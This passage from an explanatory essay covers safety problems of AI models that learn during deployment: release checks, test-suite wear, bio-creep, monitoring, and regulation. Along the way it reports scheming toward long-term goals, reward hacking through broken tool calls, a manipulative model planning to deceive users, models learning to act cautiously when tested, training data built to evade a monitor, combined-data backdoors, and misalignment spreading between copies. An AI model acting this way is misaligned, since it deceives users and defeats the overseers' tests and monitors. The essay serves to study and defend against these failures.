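MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. It would still reward a flattering answer if the user or overseer liked it, just as ordinary training would, and it wouldn't by itself have stopped Composer from making broken tool calls.

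### What a model comes to want

Rewards determine which behaviour the updates strengthen, but they don't fully determine what goals, if any, a model develops. Composer could learn to issue broken calls on hard tasks without wanting to avoid penalties, just as the two-weight assistant became more likely to create shared files without wanting anything.

Carlsmith is concerned with models that pursue goals, especially goals that extend beyond the incentivized episode. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. The model might learn to pursue coins within ten minutes, or to pursue as many coins as possible over all time. Both goals can produce the same behaviour in training, so training may reward them equally. A model with the longer-term goal might later realise that it can collect more coins by behaving well until training ends, which Carlsmith calls scheming.

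Carlsmith gives reasons both for and against expecting such goals. Goals don't usually come with time limits, so a model trained to solve a mathematics problem in five minutes might still care about the solution afterwards. But training penalises the longer-term goal whenever pursuing it reduces reward within the episode. If the model spent its five minutes writing a public appeal for somebody to solve the problem within the next century, it would get a low score.

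An open horizon weakens this second reason. A model that gives up reward now for a larger gain later loses out if the episode ends before the gain arrives. In a continuing task, the later gain counts too, as far as the discount factor or trace reaches. Episode ends also limit what a model that wants only reward has reason to attempt. In Carlsmith's example, if seizing control of the reward process would take at least six months, a model that cares only about reward within a shorter episode has no reason to start. Without an episode end, whether the model has a reason to start depends on how far into the future it cares about reward, which the discount factor used in training doesn't determine.

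Short-sighted training doesn't guarantee short-sighted goals. MONA removes the training incentive for multi-step hacks, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model may still carry them out because of a "character" it acquired in some other way. Emergent misalignment shows that training can change a model's character well beyond the behaviour it rewards.

The model's explanations are weak evidence of its goals. When Williams and colleagues let a manipulative model reason privately before answering, it almost always justified encouraging harmful behaviour by appealing to the user's well-being, even when that required misreading the situation. It sometimes planned to deceive users, supposedly for their own good. This could reflect a distorted goal, or a learned habit of justifying whatever had earned high ratings. Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about the model's intentions,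 because such reasoning may not reveal how it reaches its decisions.

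## Testing and overseeing a model that keeps changing

A test result describes the weights that were tested. If an assistant refuses 95% of a set of harmful requests in February, that result describes the model people are using for as long as the developer keeps the February weights in service. Once updates begin, it describes an earlier version than the one people are using.

The old result still says something about the new version if the developer knows how far the policy has moved. If $D$ is the KL divergence between the two versions' distributions over whole answers, the probability of any behaviour, such as refusing, can differ between them by at most

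$$\sqrt{D/2}$$

Suppose each update has a divergence of 0.000001 on harmful requests. One update can change the refusal rate by at most 0.07 percentage points. At Composer's pace, 1,000 updates would take about seven months. Over that period, the limit on the total change is about 2 points if the updates point in unrelated directions and 71 points if they all point the same way. In the worse case, the February result shows only that the assistant still refuses at least 24% of the requests.

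This reasoning also applies only to the kinds of request on which the developer measured the divergence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how a coding assistant could change in ways nobody was measuring. It might learn about exploits from security researchers with legitimate questions. It might refuse less, because users who object to a refusal often turn out to have a good reason. It might also learn to behave more cautiously whenever a request looks like a test, so a new test would be misleading too.

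### A release check, step by step

A developer can test each new version before users receive it:

1. The training program saves a set of candidate weights.
2. A test program switches learning off and runs the candidate on a suite of coding tasks, harmful requests, and harmless requests that sound dangerous.
3. It compares each score with a threshold.
4. If every score passes, the server switches to the candidate, which becomes the last good version. Otherwise, the server stays on the last good version and training resumes from there.

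For example, the thresholds might require the assistant to solve at least 89% of the coding tasks and comply with at most 2.5% of the harmful requests. A candidate that solves 90.6% but complies with 3.1% fails, even if its coding score is the highest so far.

The developer should switch learning off during tests, because the tests would otherwise become part of the model's experience and it could learn to pass them. To return to an earlier version, the developer has to restore the eligibility trace, the critic and the optimiser's records from the same moment as the weights, because all three contain information from the rejected version.

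Sometimes a fault appears only after a version has passed its tests. The developer then needs older snapshots. A thousand snapshots of an adapter with 40 million weights take 80 GB in a 16-bit format, compared with 16 TB for a full 8-billion-parameter model. If the fault persisted once it appeared, testing the middle snapshot and repeatedly halving the range would find the first bad version among 1,000 in about ten tests. But going back to the version before it discards everything useful the model has learned since, and it doesn't undo the code the faulty versions wrote.

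A suite also has to be large enough to detect the losses that matter. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, calculate the necessary size with a standard bound. To estimate a score to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, a developer needs

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

test items. For a precision of 1 point and a 0.01% chance of error, this is about 46,000. For 0.1 points, it is 4.6 million.

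Repeated use wears a suite out. If a developer chooses the next candidate in the light of earlier results, the model gradually becomes fitted to the suite. A release check has this effect even if nobody reads the answers, because each pass or fail determines the weights from which training continues. After $H$ checks there are $2^H$ possible sequences of passes and fails, and the bound has to hold for all of them:

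$$n = \frac{H \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

A precision of 1 point requires about 157,000 items for 32 checks and 3.5 million for 1,000 checks. The alternative is to replace the suite regularly, and Renggli and colleagues built an alarm to alert the developer when a replacement is due.

These are worst-case figures, and comparing two versions on the same items requires far fewer items. Suppose the candidate and the last good version get different results on only 2% of 10,000 coding tasks. The difference in their scores depends only on those 200 tasks, and its standard error is at most 0.14 percentage points. If the versions were tested on separate sets of 10,000 tasks and each solved about 90%, the standard error would be 0.42 points. Renggli and colleagues' system lets developers set conditions on the share of predictions that change between versions, and for some common conditions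 it needed up to 100 times fewer labelled items.

### Why the baseline has to stay fixed

A threshold needs some tolerance, because scores vary by chance. Suppose a developer accepts any candidate that scores no more than 0.1 points below the version before it, and every update uses up the whole allowance:

| Update | Score | Loss against the version before | Loss against the released version |
|---|---|---|---|
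| 1 | 89.9% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 89.0% | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 11 | 88.9% | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 80.0% | 0.1 | 10.0 |

All 100 updates pass when each is compared only with the version before it, yet the assistant's score falls from 90% to 80%. If the developer instead compares every candidate with the released version and tolerates a total loss of 1 point, update 11 fails and the assistant goes back to version 10. The measured score then stays at or above 89%, however many updates follow.

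Drug researchers call this gradual loss "bio-creep". It can happen when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, examined the same problem in software that keeps learning from patient data. They point out that a fixed baseline doesn't encourage improvement. An assistant that had risen from 90% to 95% could fall back to 89% and still pass. A developer can prevent this by also comparing each candidate with the best version so far.

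A fixed baseline also doesn't prevent weak versions from passing by luck. If a check has a 5% chance of passing a version that is too weak, and the training program submits 100 such versions, about five will get through. One remedy is to divide a fixed allowance for error, such as 5%, among all future checks. Check number $t$ could then have an error rate of $5\%/(t(t+1))$, which is 2.5% for the first check, 0.045% for the tenth and 0.0005% for the hundredth. Later candidates would need much stronger evidence to pass, which requires larger test suites.

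Feng and colleagues developed less wasteful rules of this kind. In their simulations, bio-creep regularly occurred under policies that didn't control the error rate over time, while their rules limited bio-creep and still approved most of the useful changes. The simulations assumed that the patient population stayed the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that the guarantees of such methods fail if the data change over time, as an assistant's requests certainly would.

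A single overall score could also hide a serious loss if, for example, the model got better at writing Rust but worse at refusing harmful requests. Feng and colleagues therefore accept a change only if no measure falls by more than its margin and at least one improves. But more measures mean more false alarms. With 20 independent measures and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the check would reject 64% of harmless updates, so each measure needs stronger evidence to block a release.

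### How often to test

Ideally a developer would test a model after every learning step, but Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, consider this infeasible for systems that adapt often and separately for each user. If a test suite requires 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each, one run produces 5 million tokens. Running it after every 500-token turn would produce 10,000 times as many tokens as the turn itself. Running it once per five-hour cycle would add less than 1% to the billions of tokens that Cursor collects in that time. But if 10,000 users each had their own adapter, testing every adapter once per cycle would take 50 billion tokens.

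A check every few hours can catch a collapse in coding ability, a sharp fall in refusals, or any other large change that the test suite measures. If users receive new weights only after the check, it catches these faults before they do harm. If the model updates live, users may encounter several hours of faulty behaviour before the check catches it.

More frequent checks wouldn't catch everything either. One turn usually changes the weights far too little for a test to detect. Rare faults are also easy to miss. If a fault appears in one request out of 100,000, a suite of 10,000 items has only about a 10% chance of triggering it. At Cursor Tab's 400 million requests a day, the same fault would occur 4,000 times daily. No test on the day of the February decision could have shown that the shared settings file would cause a conflict in March.

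Live monitoring fills some of these gaps. Behdin and colleagues advise developers to track performance, shifts in the data and safety limits during use, and to keep a fallback policy ready. However, according to Pacchiardi and colleagues, a monitor tuned to the released version may flag requests the model has since learned to handle, and may miss faults that didn't exist at release.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing the learning process before release. Evaluators would run copies of the system through long simulated deployments with different users, some of them hostile. They would pause learning at regular intervals, run the usual tests and record how the behaviour had changed. They could then train a monitor on these records to predict how a deployed copy's behaviour will change, and install a circuit-breaker that pauses or reverses learning when the predictions become unreliable.

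Pacchiardi and colleagues discuss two possible obstacles to the proposal. Tiny differences in experience may grow until prediction becomes impossible, as in weather forecasting. There may also be stable patterns of bad behaviour that no simulated deployment reaches. One example can prove that either problem exists, but no number of good runs can rule it out. If 100 simulated deployments all ended well, the true rate of bad endings could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), which would mean 300 of 10,000 separately trained assistants. Nobody has yet built such a test for a language model that updates its weights in use.

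### Are fixed models safer?

Developers usually do most of their safety training and testing after a model has acquired its main skills. If they then freeze the weights, no later training can undo that work. If the model keeps learning in deployment, its latest updates come from tasks that nobody chose with safety in mind. Chan also points out that many techniques for evaluating and aligning models assume a single, static base model. Even leaving dangerous material out of the pre-training data helps less, because the model may later learn it from users.

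How much of the earlier safety work survives depends on whether the changes are bounded and whether people can read them:

| | Readable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | A short file of notes | An adapter with a limit on divergence, or weights that stay in their cells |
| Unbounded | A collection of notes that keeps growing | Repeated updates to all the weights |

With a bound, a developer can say how far the model can be from the version that passed the tests. But In-Cell Learning showed that a bound on the weights alone doesn't guarantee good behaviour. If the model's lessons are readable, someone can find a harmful one and delete it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares removing a harmful pattern from the weights to brain surgery that nobody knows how to perform reliably.

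Readable changes are also easier to check automatically. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* scores edits to an agent's skill files, written instructions that the agent can revise. A text-embedding model converts the old and new versions into lists of numbers, and a linear model uses the difference to predict whether the edit makes the agent more or less likely to seek sensitive data. It classified 91.2% of 68 labelled edits correctly. This is a small test of a single trait, and it assesses the file's text, which may not match what the agent does.

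For opaque changes, the Oxford initiative suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals survive each batch of updates. This could take fewer resources than running thousands of prompts and might give earlier warning. But the initiative acknowledges that the tools don't exist yet, since current methods for studying a model's internals rely on the model staying the same.

Behdin and colleagues reply that freezing a model doesn't make it safe. Users, software and safety rules all change, so a fixed policy either degrades or needs people to step in, and both carry risks. A frozen coding assistant might keep recommending a library for months after someone finds a security hole in it. A continual learner could also adapt to a new safety rule without the developer training a new model.

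Each side has evidence for part of its case. In the walking-robot experiments, the frozen policy almost always failed once conditions changed, while the best streaming learners regained much of their ability, at least for a time. But in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, a few rounds of fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals. Training on a reward can correct only the behavior that the reward measures. For example, a coding assistant rewarded when programmers accept its suggestions may learn to avoid a broken library, but that reward doesn't reinforce refusing requests for malware.

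Tests can also distinguish the two kinds of failure. A frozen model gives the same distribution of answers to the same prompts in the same setting, so any decline must come from new requests or a changed world. A learner can also get worse at the old prompts. A developer could measure both effects by keeping a frozen copy of the learner and testing both models on an old suite and a fresh sample of requests. If the learner scores lower than the frozen copy on the old suite, its updates have made it lose some ability, and if the frozen copy scores lower than the learner on the fresh sample, the copy is out of date.

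Developers can also hold each new version of a model until it passes a release check, which is a middle option between freezing the model and letting it update unchecked. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining can count as continual learning, but they object when people outside the system decide when and how it happens. Their objection makes sense for an agent exploring another planet, but a coding assistant would lose very little from the delay. If a frozen assistant lost a full point of performance each month, waiting five hours for a check would lose about 0.007 points. Skipping the check is therefore justified only if the world changes substantially within hours, and Behdin and colleagues do not establish that in any of their arguments about software or users.

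### Bad data in the stream

Testing the weights is the last chance to stop a bad update, but a developer can also try to remove harmful data before training. Some of this data arrives by accident, but people may also plant it, for example by holding many ordinary-looking conversations and rewarding the answers that suit their purposes. The usual defence is a monitor, often another language model, that rejects suspicious data.

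Recent experiments show that such a monitor can miss harmful data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told Anthropic's model Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned but pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. Claude could practise against the monitor and, given enough attempts, succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. An outside attacker normally couldn't practise this way, so the experiment doesn't show how easily one could get harmful data past the monitor.

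Harm can also come from a combination of data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean, contrasting examples to poisoned ones that had little effect by themselves could create a hidden backdoor, a behaviour that appears mainly when the input contains a particular feature. Developers would normally expect clean data to weaken the effect of poisoned examples.

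This is a problem for a model that learns in deployment, because Monday's conversations might become harmful only in combination with Tuesday's. Reviewing each conversation separately would miss the problem, and reviewing each day's data as a batch might miss it too. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned fairly small language models on prepared datasets, so we don't know how often ordinary use would produce such combinations. A developer could test the weights after training on the accumulated data, but the tests would probably miss a backdoor unless they happened to include the feature that activates it.

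Screening also affects what the model learns. If the monitor discards every conversation about computer security, the model never receives a penalty for bad answers on that subject. Composer's broken tool calls spread for the same reason.

Streaming learning makes all of this harder because it stores no experiences. The developer has to screen each one on arrival, without later data to compare it with. If someone discovers planted data a month later, the developer can restore old weights but can't rerun that month's training with the bad conversations removed. Keeping a log makes both the comparison and the retraining possible, but users lose some privacy.

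### One update for every user

When all users share the same weights, a bad update reaches everyone. Suppose 10,000 developers each complete a turn every ten minutes, and a new version does something harmful in one turn out of 1,000. In five hours they complete 300,000 turns, and about 300 go wrong. If the company first gives the new version to 1% of the developers, only about three turns go wrong in that time, and there is still a 95% chance of at least one failure that a monitor could notice. For a fault that occurs once in 100,000 turns, that chance is only 3%. A gradual release therefore limits the damage from common faults but won't reveal most rare ones.

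Giving each user a separate adapter would confine a bad update to that user, but developers would have thousands of models to test, and each model would have far less experience to learn from.

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes a more serious possibility, in which a model behaves well in nearly all situations but adopts a dangerous long-term goal in a few that occur only in real use. Tests before release would probably miss this. The affected copies would then have a reason to pass the goal on, because more copies working towards it would make success more likely. Today they could do this through shared files or text on the internet. A trait can also spread during deployment without any such plan. Redwood Research gives the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a period called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X.

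Redwood Research mentions online training as a speculative future way for behaviour to spread between copies of a model, but considers such spread quite unlikely for current models, which plan too poorly and are too easily noticed. If weights did update from use, a model could influence other copies without access to their files. It would only have to behave in a way that earned reward in its own conversations, and the next shared update would carry some of that behaviour to every other copy. A record of harmless updates would give limited reassurance, because the model may become more capable as it learns.

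### What the law requires after a change

Most AI law treats a model as a finished product. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, notes that both the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply some of their rules based on how much computing power was used to train a model. Training compute is a rough measure of what a model can do at release, and both this measure and a pre-release audit become less accurate if the model gains abilities in use.

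Both laws cover later changes. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. A coding assistant would not normally be high-risk, but providers of general-purpose models generally have to keep their technical documentation up to date. The European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules in November 2025, so their start dates may differ from those in the original text.

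SB 53, as signed in 2025, requires developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Neither law specifies how many small updates amount to a substantial modification. If a company compared the model after each five-hour update only with the previous version, it might never report a substantial change, however much the model had changed since its last assessment.

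American rules for medical devices deal with this more directly. In 2019 the Food and Drug Administration proposed that a manufacturer describe in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will keep the device safe. Once the agency approved the plan, the manufacturer could make those changes without a new review each time. In 2022 Congress gave the agency legal authority to approve such plans. The approach suits a learner whose changes are predictable, such as a scanner that becomes more accurate on the same kind of image. Such a plan would be much harder to write for a general assistant whose users may teach it almost anything.

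It is also unclear who should be liable for harm. In an example from Wilf-Townsend, a developer trains a model not to discriminate, a software company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use gradually makes it discriminate again. The agent causes the change but has little ability to notice or prevent it, while the developer has the expertise but no longer controls the model. Liability is simpler when users share the same weights, because the company that runs the updates can test every version and undo any update. When weights change separately for each user, perhaps on the user's own computer, nobody has both the knowledge and the control needed to prevent harm.
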